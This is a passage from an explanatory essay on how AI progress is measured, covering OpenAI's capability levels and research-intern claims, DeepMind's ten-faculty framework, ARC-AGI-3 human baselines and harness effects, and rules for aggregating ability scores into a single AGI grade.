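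The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems.

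Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release without endorsing the findings.

A Lean proof can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and that the result is new. Even if Lean had verified every solution that GPT-5 found in October 2025, Weil's claim would still have been wrong because the solutions were not new.

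Mathematicians also have to understand a proof before they can learn much from it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Others were more enthusiastic, including Michael Douglas of Harvard, who said the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

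It is also unclear how much of the creative work the model did. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspected the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine on this point and hasn't published the prompts. A model that chose good questions would have a stronger claim to be an "Innovator" than one that only answered them.

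#### How far anyone has checked the agents

The evidence about agents is harder for outsiders to check. They can read the manuscripts and look for errors, but they can't repeat the classification of agents' work without OpenAI's internal records. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its own agents had succeeded at its researchers' tasks, and it excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. It called its measurement efforts preliminary.

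An intervention also doesn't prove that an agent would have failed alone. A researcher may step in to save time, or because she has changed her mind about what she wants. And the agents in the September report may not have used the model that wrote the mathematics.

There is some evidence that the mathematical model could work alone for long periods. According to Mint, OpenAI said the Navier–Stokes solution took about 88 hours to develop. That is more than three and a half days, which sounds like the stricter version of level 3. But long, unattended work on proofs is only limited evidence that a system can do the rest of an agent's job, because a mathematical problem usually has a fixed goal, while an agent working for a user has to deal with software that breaks and instructions that turn out to be incomplete.

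By the short definitions, OpenAI's systems had already reached both level 3 and level 4. By the stricter ones, the evidence that they can make discoveries (level 4) looks stronger than the evidence that they can act reliably for several days (level 3), even though level 4 is supposed to come later. The comparison doesn't prove that OpenAI reached level 4 first.

### A planning aid

Defenders of the stages can accept this and reply that OpenAI designed them to help with planning and communication. A company needs to tell its staff what it will work on next and its investors where it is heading. For that purpose, "chatbots, then reasoners, then agents" is clear and easy to remember, and it doesn't have to be true of every possible AI system.

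The list has also predicted fairly well what OpenAI would emphasize. The company launched its reasoning models two months after the staff meeting, Altman then turned to agents, and announcements about discoveries followed in 2026. This deserves some credit, but less than a successful prediction about AI in general would, because OpenAI helps decide the order by choosing what to build.

However, numbered stages can encourage unrealistic expectations. People who hear that a company has moved from level 1 to level 2 may expect it to reach the remaining levels in order, and may assume that it has completed the earlier ones. But OpenAI's reasoners still make reasoning mistakes, and its agents still need help. Goldman pointed out that OpenAI could also suddenly announce that it had jumped a level or two.

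### The research intern and the automated researcher

OpenAI has also set goals with dates. In an October 2025 livestream, Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026).

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, according to its own measurements, it had reached the first goal, a research intern. It defined this as a system that does clearly specified research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said it was making strong progress towards the second goal, an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

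The definition of the intern may have become easier to meet. Will Douglas Heaven earlier interviewed OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. A summary of his article describes the planned intern as autonomous and able to tackle tasks of a few days "independently". By September, the intern was described as working "under human direction". The two descriptions are compatible if a person sets the task and the agent does it alone, but they are harder to reconcile if the person has to keep stepping in, as people did in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Those tasks took at most one working day, so they provide little evidence about tasks lasting several days.

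OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published on 18 November, gave more detailed results. From March to October, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

The November figures measure something different from the September one. If agents attempt 100 tasks, complete 35 alone, complete another 40 with help and fail at 25, they succeed autonomously on 35% of tasks, and people intervene in 53% of the successful ones (40 of 75). Both reports could therefore describe similar performance, although they cover different months.

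The rise since March probably reflects real improvement, but OpenAI cautioned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026). If researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of that work, the success rate rises even if the agents stay the same.

Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents still struggled with research judgement and experiment planning, and work that looked complete could contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct.

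An automated researcher would also need good ideas of its own. Infobae reported that OpenAI asked its staff where the central ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest phase of training) credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring credited all the ideas they named to people.

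These are recollections from people who work for the company, but they are more relevant to the 2028 goal than a statement that OpenAI is at level 3 or 4. The dated goals are better for tracking progress than the five stages because they specify a kind of work and a deadline, and the intern goal later included a rough length of task. They still lack a pass mark, however. Altman's 2025 wording did not include the share of tasks an intern had to complete or the amount of help it could have, so OpenAI was free to decide in September 2026 that its agents had done enough. It could avoid the same problem with the automated researcher by publishing those numbers before March 2028.

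## Comparing AI systems with people

DeepMind's levels depend on a comparison with people, which most of OpenAI's stages leave out. "Better than half of people" has a definite meaning only when someone specifies which people took the test, what the test contained, and under what conditions they and the AI system took it. Changing any of these can move a system by a level or more.

### One score, two percentiles

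Suppose an AI system scores 72 on a writing test. Among all adults, scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. Among skilled adults, the mean is 75 and the standard deviation is 10. To find the system's percentile in either group, we subtract the group's mean from 72, divide by its standard deviation, and look up what share of a bell curve lies below the result.

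| Reference group | Standard deviations from the mean | Share of people scoring below 72 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | (72 − 50) ÷ 15 = 1.47 | 93% |
| Skilled adults | (72 − 75) ÷ 10 = −0.30 | 38% |

The system is at about the 93rd percentile of all adults and the 38th percentile of skilled adults. Under the 2023 thresholds it isn't yet Competent at writing, but anyone who mistakenly ranked it against all adults would call it Expert. To be Competent it needs a score of 75, which only about 5% of all adults reach. The average adult scores 50, which beats fewer than 1% of skilled adults.

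Both percentiles are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. A publisher who might replace a professional writer with the system needs the comparison with skilled adults. Someone who wants to know whether AI can do what people typically can, as in Legg's definition of AGI, needs the broader comparison.

The human baseline also depends on which tasks are included. For ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the developers reported that, on average, 75% of the people who attempted a final test pair solved it. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that this average apparently comes mostly from the large public training set, which is easier. If so, a system that scored 75% on the harder puzzles would have done better on them than the average person.

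### DeepMind's ten faculties

In a March 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues drew on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to divide thinking into ten faculties. The first eight are building blocks, and the last two combine several of the others. The table also shows the five faculties for which DeepMind sought new tests in a public competition.

| Faculty | What it covers | In the competition |
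|---|---|---|
| Perception | extracting and processing information from the senses | |
| Generation | producing text, speech, movements and computer actions | |
| Attention | focusing on what matters | yes |
| Learning | acquiring new knowledge and skills | yes |
| Memory | storing and retrieving information over time | |
| Reasoning | drawing valid conclusions | |
| Metacognition | knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | yes |
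| Executive functions | planning, resisting impulses and switching approach | yes |
| Problem solving | finding solutions in particular domains | |
| Social cognition | interpreting social information and responding suitably | yes |

Burnell and colleagues propose a three-stage procedure for testing a system:

1. Give it a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty, vary in difficulty and format, and stay private so that the system can't have met them in training. An independent third party should audit the tasks and the results.
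2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, response format and tools.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms. The ten results form its "cognitive profile".

The people in the second stage should be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school diploma. Burnell and colleagues wanted a broad sample, but one with the knowledge and abilities that people usually develop through schooling and adult life. They don't specify a country.

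This reference group is much broader than the skilled adults used in the 2023 grid, so a given percentile will usually be easier to reach. A system at the 50th percentile on all ten faculties could still be far below Competent on the 2023 grid. Converting one result into the other requires scores from both groups.

Comparing systems with the broader group helps when skill is hard to define. Testers can find people who are skilled at programming or writing English, but it's hard to say who is skilled at paying attention. The comparison is less useful for specialist knowledge. Most people with a high-school education know little contract law, so a system could easily beat the median on legal problems and still be no use to a law firm.

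### Reading a profile

Burnell and colleagues give three example profiles. A system that scores below the human median on at least one faculty is likely to struggle in some real situations. One that scores above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many. One at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but the researchers would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, since no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. Their chart for this last profile shows an even stronger system, which beats the best person in the sample on every faculty. They explain in a footnote that beating the best person would be an awkward test because it is difficult to quantify the uncertainty around a maximum.

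The second profile is more demanding than it sounds, because few people would have it. If the ten faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would beat the median on all of them (½ to the tenth power). People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, so the true share would be higher, but still well below half.

Each of the ten results would be uncertain. Burnell and colleagues name three main reasons:

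- Poor prompts or a narrow choice of tasks can make the results uninformative.
- A test may fail to isolate the faculty it is meant to measure, or the system may have seen the test data before.
- AI systems generate their answers partly at random, so the same system can produce very different results when it repeats a task.

Using a sample of people to estimate a system's percentile also adds error. If a system outscores 93 of 100 randomly chosen people, the 95% confidence interval for its true percentile runs from about 86 to 97, so we couldn't be sure it had passed the 90th.

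Burnell and colleagues don't think existing benchmarks are enough to evaluate these abilities reliably. Good tests exist for some areas, such as problem solving and world knowledge, but the researchers see large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the better tests are also fully public, so developers may have trained systems on the answers, deliberately or not. The researchers say they are working with academics on private tests.

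### What the competition produced

DeepMind ran the competition with Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, from 17 March to 16 April 2026. According to the announcement by Burnell and colleagues, the prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in each of the five tracks and $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall.

*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by the blogger zxsimon, describes Turn Bench, his team's winning entry in one of the tracks, which tests executive functions with simple turn-based games. In one group of games, the player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes, and a good player notices and switches plans. In one run, Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, wrote that committing to the farm had been "a critical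 mistake", but then concluded that it had to finish what it had started and kept building.

The games in the other group are simplified Pokémon battles with hidden rules about which creature beats which. They were harder for the models, but all five of zxsimon's human testers found them easy.

Five people are enough to catch a game that is broken or confusing, but too few to estimate a percentile. Even if only 55% of the population could win a game, five people chosen at random would all win it about one time in twenty. DeepMind's procedure requires a large representative sample, which entrants would have struggled to recruit in the month they had.

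Little information is available about the other winners. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on a trade blog, reports that the results came out on 1 June and that a grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognize their own uncertainty. It also repeats complaints from the Hacker News forum that another winning entry was obviously AI-written. An AI-written entry could still contain a good test, so it matters more whether anyone has validated the winning tests.

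Some tests of metacognition at least rank real models. *Prajna-Bench* (raman369ai, 2026), a competition entry, tested seven models on 100 items each in three independent runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 0.58 on the benchmark's own scale, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.53. The leaderboard lists only models, so it doesn't show how either compares with a person. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026), another Kaggle benchmark, tests whether models' confidence matches their accuracy. Oliveira warns in the subtitle that it is "not a validated metacognition scale".

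Nobody appears to have published a full cognitive profile of a real system. The competition alone could not have produced one because it covered only half of the faculties.

On 24 November 2026, DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of 544 prompts that Kelly (2026) introduced in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. It tests whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time, as Rojas (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. A model that gets a question right 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of getting it right ten times in a row.

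The launch included a second contest that offers $50,000 for tasks that leading models still fail. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but tasks chosen because AI fails them are not a representative sample. Scores on them would make AI look worse in comparison with people than it is overall.

### What 100% means on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation has collected far more human data than most benchmark developers. The games in its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Each person had only one attempt at any given game.

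ARC Prize says the benchmark is "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people beat each game, usually out of about ten who tried. A typical person might not be able to beat them all. On the 25 public games, participants won 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game beat it, but only 2 of 14 beat the hardest. ARC Prize had removed or revised games that were too difficult for people, so the human success rate partly reflects how it chose the games.

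An AI system's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many levels it completes and how few actions it takes. On each level, ARC Prize compares the system with the median player among only those who completed that level. A system scores 100% if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the median player for that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%. A newspaper could therefore reasonably describe either 48% or 100% as "human level".

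In *momom2's Shortform*, the online commentator momom2 calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to get a striking result. He objects that the scoring sets the human baseline at 100% no matter what share of people solved a game, and that it hides superhuman performance.

The accusation of p-hacking is too strong, since ARC Prize published the solve counts and explained what it meant by "solvable". Two successes out of 14 show that a game is possible without special training. But momom2 is right that this is the wrong figure to compare with an AI system's score. The 42% success rate on the public games or OpenAI's estimate of 48% would better reflect how ordinary people did.

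ARC Prize also defines efficiency narrowly. It counts only moves that affect the game, not reasoning steps or calls to software tools. A system that thinks for an hour and then makes one good move counts as more efficient than a person who finds the answer with three quick experiments. This measure suits a test of how much experience a player needs to learn a game, but it doesn't show which player is faster or cheaper.

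### The same model with two harnesses

The ARC-AGI-3 results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 show how much test conditions can matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the visible notes it selects. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests, and the software compresses long conversations so that earlier work isn't lost.

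ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six settings for how much reasoning the model does:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely reported scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, the gap between harnesses ranges from 36 percentage points at "max" to 80 at "low". More reasoning generally helped with the Standard harness, although the model did better with none than with a little. The setting made little difference with the Provider Adapter. The best Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

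With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Someone who had seen only the Standard results would have concluded that Astra performed much worse than that baseline.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, announced the 99.9% score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people then compared it with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored on the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this comparison without mentioning the harnesses. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

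OpenAI had already shown in July that the harness affected Sol's score. The official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and compressed the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize found a similar effect when it tested Astra.

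### Testing the model or the whole system

ARC Prize argues for the Standard harness mainly because it is the same for every company, so differences in score reflect differences between models. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these minimal conditions.

Another reason is that engineers who know a game can build a harness that does much of the thinking for the model, so the score partly measures the engineers' work. The Decoder reports that in testing with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a task known in advance, while leading models at the time scored below 1% on the benchmark as a whole.

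Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including any built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, so outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest of the system. A test of the model alone would also be a poor guide to the product people use.

They acknowledge the odd implication that, if a better harness makes a system more intelligent, a person presumably becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also defeat the purpose of a test. If a system looks up historical events on the internet, a test meant to measure its memory measures its ability to search instead. Burnell and colleagues recommend at least giving the people in the comparison the same tools.

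For ARC-AGI-3, this recommendation supports using the Provider Adapter. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and they would play much worse if they kept only a few notes after every move. The worry about human ingenuity is also weaker here, because retained reasoning and compressed conversations are general features of OpenAI's products, not designed for these games. However, ARC Prize can't see the hidden reasoning, so it can't check exactly what the model carries over.

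Comparisons with people are less fair when a system can write and run programs. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it built its own tools for individual games, including a maze solver. The human testers had no code tools or scratch pad, so their results are not fairly comparable with Astra's. ARC Prize therefore treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

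A model can't be tested entirely alone, because some software has to show it the game and determine how much of the past it can see. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, and the Provider Adapter is better for comparing Astra with people. ARC Prize plans to report scores from both, clearly labelled. A level based on either score would apply to that combination of model and harness.

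### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

Even with a good sample and fair conditions, a test that works on people may measure something else in a machine. For example, people who are good at repeating strings of digits, a common test of short-term memory, also tend to reason well, but a tape recorder can repeat the digits perfectly without being able to reason.

Psychologists have a name for the property that is missing in the tape recorder's case, measurement invariance. A test has it if test-takers with the same ability have the same chances of getting each score, whichever group they belong to:

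f(x | θ, g) = f(x | θ)

Here x is the score, θ is the ability, g is the group (people or machines), and f gives the probability of each score. Once we know a test-taker's ability, knowing whether it is a person or a machine shouldn't change the probability of each score. A model that has memorized the answers will score too high for its ability, and one whose harness discards its reasoning may score too low.

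A spelling test is a worse guide to how well a language model reads than to how well a person reads. An adult who can't spell common words probably reads badly too. But Burnell and colleagues note that language models have trouble with spelling because they take in text as chunks of characters instead of individual letters. A model can therefore understand an essay very well and still do badly on a spelling test.

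Confidence is another difficult case. The obvious way to test whether someone knows the limits of their knowledge is to ask how sure they are. zxsimon suspects that a model's stated confidence may be a by-product of its training that has no influence on what it does next. He suggests making it bet. Suppose a correct answer wins $1, a wrong one loses $3, and declining to answer costs nothing. If p is the model's chance of being right, answering pays on average

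p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

which is positive only when p is above 75%. A model that answers is therefore acting as if it were more than 75% sure, whatever it says about its confidence. The inference assumes that the model is rational, indifferent to risk and trying to win money, which is itself uncertain.

Desai and colleagues could not separate "reasoning" benchmarks from "knowledge" benchmarks, which gives some reason to doubt that human categories carry over neatly to AI systems. But this isn't direct evidence against the ten faculties, because they studied existing AI benchmarks, not DeepMind's planned tests. Human abilities are also correlated to some extent, so a similar overlap in AI systems wouldn't by itself rule out the categories.

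Burnell and colleagues can reply that their framework, like the 2023 levels, concerns what a system accomplishes, not how. A planning test therefore only needs to predict how well a machine handles work that requires planning. Decades of evidence link people's test results to their professional success, as zxsimon notes, but little such evidence exists for language models. He concedes that Turn Bench does not closely resemble real work and has not been shown to give stable results when the prompts change.

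Burnell and colleagues also say that the links between the faculties and real-world performance still need empirical work. Researchers could start with planning, by testing many AI systems and then giving each one projects that last several days. If the systems with high planning scores finished no more projects than the others, the test would be a poor measure of planning in machines, even if it worked well on people.

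## Uneven abilities and a single grade

Suppose a system has a trustworthy score for each of ten abilities. Giving it a single level still requires an aggregation rule, which combines the ten scores. If a system is about equally good at everything, any sensible rule gives much the same answer. But current AI systems are better at some abilities than others, so the choice of rule can decide which of two systems counts as more advanced.

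### Three ways to combine ten scores

Imagine that System A scores 90 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, while System B scores 60 on all ten.

| Aggregation rule | System A | System B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 81 | 60 | A |
| Minimum | 0 | 60 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 60 | B |

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero reduces it to zero.

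The best rule depends on the work. Suppose each score is a success rate, so that a score of 60 in an ability, for instance, means the system gets 60% of the tasks needing that ability right. If every job needs just one ability, and the ten come up equally often, A completes 81% of jobs and B completes 60%, matching their averages. If every job needs all ten, and success at one doesn't affect the others, A completes none and B completes 0.6% (0.6 to the tenth power). The minimum and the geometric mean then rank the systems correctly, but a grade of 60 greatly overstates B's usefulness.

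Most work falls somewhere in between. If each job needs two different abilities, A completes 81% of the jobs that don't involve the ability it lacks and none of those that do. B completes 36% of both kinds. B is more useful only if more than five in nine jobs involve the ability A lacks, and nobody can tell from the scores whether they do.

Averaging requires an interval scale, with points worth the same on every test. The geometric mean also requires a true zero, but a score of 0 may only mean that the test was too hard to detect a slight ability. If an easier test had given A 5 points on the tenth ability, A's geometric mean would be 67 and it would rank above B.

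### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published with 32 co-authors in October 2025, grades AI by its average score across ten abilities. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI.

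| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **AGI Score** | **27%** | **57%** |

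Of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, 13 came from reasoning and mathematics and 10 from seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 couldn't do at all. GPT-5 gained nothing on storing new memories, such as what a user said yesterday. Both models also got 0 of the 4 memory retrieval points for avoiding hallucinations, or made-up facts. Within reasoning, GPT-5 failed at "adaptation", which means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt.

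To score a system, Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks it must be able to do, give examples, and leave people to judge by hand whether it can do them, using the best tests available at the time. Because there is no fixed set of questions, a company would find it harder to inflate its score by training on the answers. The drawback is that graders may arrive at different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and suggest that readers decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

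Strengths can also hide weaknesses from a grader. A model that can't store memories may instead reread a very long record of past conversations each time it answers, and one that recalls facts unreliably may search the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. Still, a user whose work takes only an afternoon may not care how the system remembers earlier steps.

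Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. The list of abilities is also a choice. If we merged the two kinds of long-term memory into one ability and weighted the resulting nine equally, GPT-5's score would rise to 61% with no improvement in its performance. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system with a kind of amnesia could score 90% overall despite scoring zero on memory storage. They recommend reporting the ten ability scores alongside the total.

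These results are for old models. In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still gave the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published a newer AGI Score. GPT-5's zero for adaptation is probably an especially poor guide to current systems, since GPT-6 Astra has done well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions.

More recent single-number scores, such as the Capabilities Index from the research organization Epoch AI, don't measure how close a model is to AGI. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on that index, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162.5. The increase shows progress on the index, but it can't be converted into a percentage of AGI.

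### A score that penalizes weak spots

About a month after the AGI Score appeared, the computer scientist Fares Fourati objected to its use of the average. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that human abilities depend on one another (poor working memory limits reasoning, for example), so excellence elsewhere shouldn't cancel out a severe weakness. He wants a score that rewards "coherent sufficiency", or adequate ability in every essential area.

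He starts with a family of averages called generalized means. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ,

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n]^(1/p)

The number p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When p is 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. The formula is undefined at 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean. At −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight. As p falls towards minus infinity, M(p) approaches the lowest score.

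Fourati doesn't pick one value of p. He averages M(p) over the whole range from −1 to 1:

coherence score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

System B scores 60 under this rule because all its abilities are equal, whereas System A falls from an average of 81 to the low 30s. Fourati rescored the two GPT models, using a total of 58% for GPT-5 where Hendrycks and colleagues now give 57%:

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
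|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence score | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 scored 0 on memory storage, so its geometric mean should strictly be 0. It is 16% only because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If GPT-5 had scored 1% on memory storage, its geometric mean would have been about 39%. The geometric mean is therefore most sensitive to scores near 0, where people grading by hand are least able to tell a slight ability from none.

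Fourati compares his results with other benchmarks to support them. GPT-5's 24% is close to its scores of about 10% to 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, depending on the version, and GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. But there is no reason to expect percentages on different tests to match, and one can find a benchmark to match almost any number. Fourati's appendix lists GPT-5.1 at 94% on one mathematics competition and 1% on another.

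That appendix also compares four real models from 2025 on 17 benchmarks, and their ranking depends on the rule. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2% to 56.5%) but a lower geometric mean (39.7% to 42.3%). GPT-5.1 would lead under both rules without one test of understanding computer screens, on which it scored 3.5% and Claude scored 36.2%. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest coherence score on these benchmarks, at 67%, but this can't be compared with GPT-5's 24% because the tests are different.

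It is also unclear how far down the stricter rule should apply, because each of the ten abilities is itself an average of narrower ones. When Fourati used a weighted geometric mean within on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's result fell from 70% to 19%. He takes this to suggest that even 24% overall is generous. But if we divide any mind's abilities finely enough, we will find something it can't do, and a rule under which any zero sharply lowers the total will give that mind a score near zero.

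### Degrees of generality

DeepMind's grid raises the problem in another form, because it has only two columns, narrow and general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind object that generality "manifests in degrees rather than as a binary property". To forecast an agent's effects, they argue, we need to know how narrow or general it is. They propose six grades:

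| Grade | What the system can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | no task in any domain | |
| G.1 | one specific task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | a set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | tasks in most human cognitive domains | |
| G.5 | all human cognitive tasks | |

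These grades improve on two columns for systems like Waymo's car, which does much more than play one game but can't write a letter. They are less helpful for the systems people argue about most. ChatGPT-3.5 and the later, more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet both get G.3, and the next grade requires success in a majority of human cognitive domains, which again raises the problem of what counts as "most". The grades also refer to "mastery" without specifying how good a system has to be.

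Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each system four separate ratings instead of one grade: generality, autonomy, the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and "efficacy", which is how much it can affect its environment. Waymo's car rates lower than ChatGPT-3.5 on generality but higher on the other three. A regulator worried about physical harm would look first at the car, while one worried about effects across many industries might start with the chatbot.

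In *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), the mathematician Przemyslaw Chojecki sets a stricter condition. He groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use. A system's result in a family is its worst score on any set of tests in that family. To reach a level, the system must meet that level's threshold in every family and keep meeting the thresholds when testers vary the tests within set limits. He treats the list of family results as primary and a single combined score as optional.

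Chojecki's rule and the generality grades can rank the same systems in opposite orders. If mastery means a score of at least 80, System A has mastered nine of ten domains and reaches G.4, while System B has mastered none. If he required a score of at least 50 in every family for a level, B would reach that level and A would not.

One advantage of separate thresholds is that a designer could demand a lot of reasoning and very little musical judgement, whereas the plain minimum treats a weakness in either as equally serious. However, Chojecki gives no numerical thresholds or test results, so nobody can yet use his levels to classify a real system.

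Requiring a pass in every family also makes test errors matter more. Suppose a system's true score is 60 in each of ten families, every threshold is 55, and each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The system will fail at least one test about four times in five. A failure would be even more likely with more tests, or with one badly designed test that marks correct answers wrong. Such errors affect an average much less.

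### Does one factor explain the results?

A single grade leaves out less if AI abilities rise and fall together, but Desai and colleagues left open whether they do. Human abilities do to some extent, and psychologists call the common element g, for general intelligence. It typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences in people's results across a set of tests.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute looked for a similar factor in AI models. He collected published scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though only 42% of the possible scores were available. He then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. If one combination captures nearly all of the variation, a single number is enough to describe how the models differ.

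Among the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, one factor explained 90% of the variation in scores. Some of that was because later models were better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77%, which is still higher than is usual for people.

He also found signs that the factor was weakening. On the same five benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the next six months. On a set of four benchmarks, its share fell to 64% after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. Krakauer attributes the decline to companies specializing in different methods, and argues that AI is developing along more dimensions instead of converging on one general ability.

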